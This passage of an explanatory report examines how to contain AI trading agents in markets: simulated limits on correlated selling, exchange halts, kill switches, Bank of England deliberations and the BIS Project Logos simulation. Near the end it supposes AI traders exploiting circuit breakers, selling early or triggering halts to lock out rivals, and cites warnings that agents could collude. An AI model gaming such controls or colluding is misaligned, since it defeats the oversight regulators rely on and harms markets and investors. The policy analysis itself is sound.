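- Giving agents different thresholds for cutting risk, so that they didn't all sell at the same moment, made those falls 52% smaller.
- Capping the agents' combined trading at 10% of a day's volume, once it had passed 20%, made them 35% smaller.

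The three limits together reduced the falls by 63%, with no measurable cost to clients. They also reduced the largest moves in individual shares, which are closer to the carmaker example, by about a third. Dividing the agents among ten equal providers had no effect on the falls. The cap alone restricted trading on 15% of days, but on fewer than 1% when combined with the other two limits, because the agents then seldom traded enough to reach it.

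These results come from a simulation without arbitrageurs, who could have softened the falls or worsened them by trading ahead of the agents. The cap would also require someone to add up the agents' trades on every platform as they happened.

None of these limits would stop a tilt of 0.1 points if it moved slowly enough. They also don't apply to votes, but a fund could hold back any ballot on which the new and old versions of the model produce different votes until a person has reviewed it. Most of these reviews would come in spring, when voting teams are busiest.

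### Halting the market

American exchanges stop all share trading if the main index falls by 7% in a day. The 2013 White House hoax moved the index by only 0.9%, and one company's 4% fall would barely affect it. The halt therefore protects against a crash, but smaller price moves like these would not trigger it.

The Bank of England has been considering trading halts aimed at AI. Its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets, according to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). In her June speech, Breeden suggested research into whether circuit breakers or kill switches could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, and whether developers could build public aims into the agents' objectives.

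By the end of September, the Bank of England's governor was calling for a kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In November, committee member Jonathan Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that month that the committee had also examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information. The Bank does not appear to have published a design that specifies what would trigger a halt or which orders it would stop.

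Choosing which orders to halt is also difficult. A halt on AI trading could block orders from agents that trade without human approval, if brokers labelled those orders. It would not block a manager who sells after reading a model's summary, because the manager places an ordinary order.

Switching off AI systems could also do harm. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion among experts from finance, technology and universities. Some members worried that a kill switch might unintentionally disrupt critical functions. Members also noted that agents may act too fast for existing halts and escalation procedures.

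Brunnermeier explains how a kill switch, which lets a regulator shut down trading software, could itself cause damage. Suppose a bank's software has bought €50 million of shares for a client and is halfway through selling futures to protect the bank against a fall. If a regulator switches it off then, the bank is left with €25 million of unprotected shares. Other firms may face *margin calls*, demands for more cash to secure their positions, and have no working system to sell with. Trading algorithms also supply most of the market's standing offers to buy and sell, so prices could fall further once they stop. Brunnermeier calls the kill switch partly an illusion, because a market that depends on AI trading may be unable to function without it.

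Ordinary circuit breakers have a better record of helping to contain crashes, because they give people time to work out what is happening. But AI traders could learn to exploit them. They might sell early because a halt is near, making it more likely, or trigger one on purpose to lock rivals out.

Brunnermeier would keep a separate, slower market for people, so that essential trading could move there if regulators had to switch off the AI market. Splitting trading in two would make buyers and sellers harder to find on ordinary days. The slower market would also protect against a faulty shared model only if the people trading in it weren't following that model's advice.

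Central banks are building a simulation to study some of these questions, which Breeden mentioned in June. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, runs the work, *Project Logos* (2026), with the Bank of England and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank. The researchers will let language models manage portfolios in a simulated market and compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. They want to learn which conditions make the models' decisions more or less alike.

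According to a poster for BIS's *Project Logos*, the team will also study how the models behave under stress, explore ways to influence them, and report on a first working version. The project does not appear to have published any results yet. Its published aims don't mention changing the model or its instructions partway through a run, which would be the most direct test of how an update spreads and which controls stop it.
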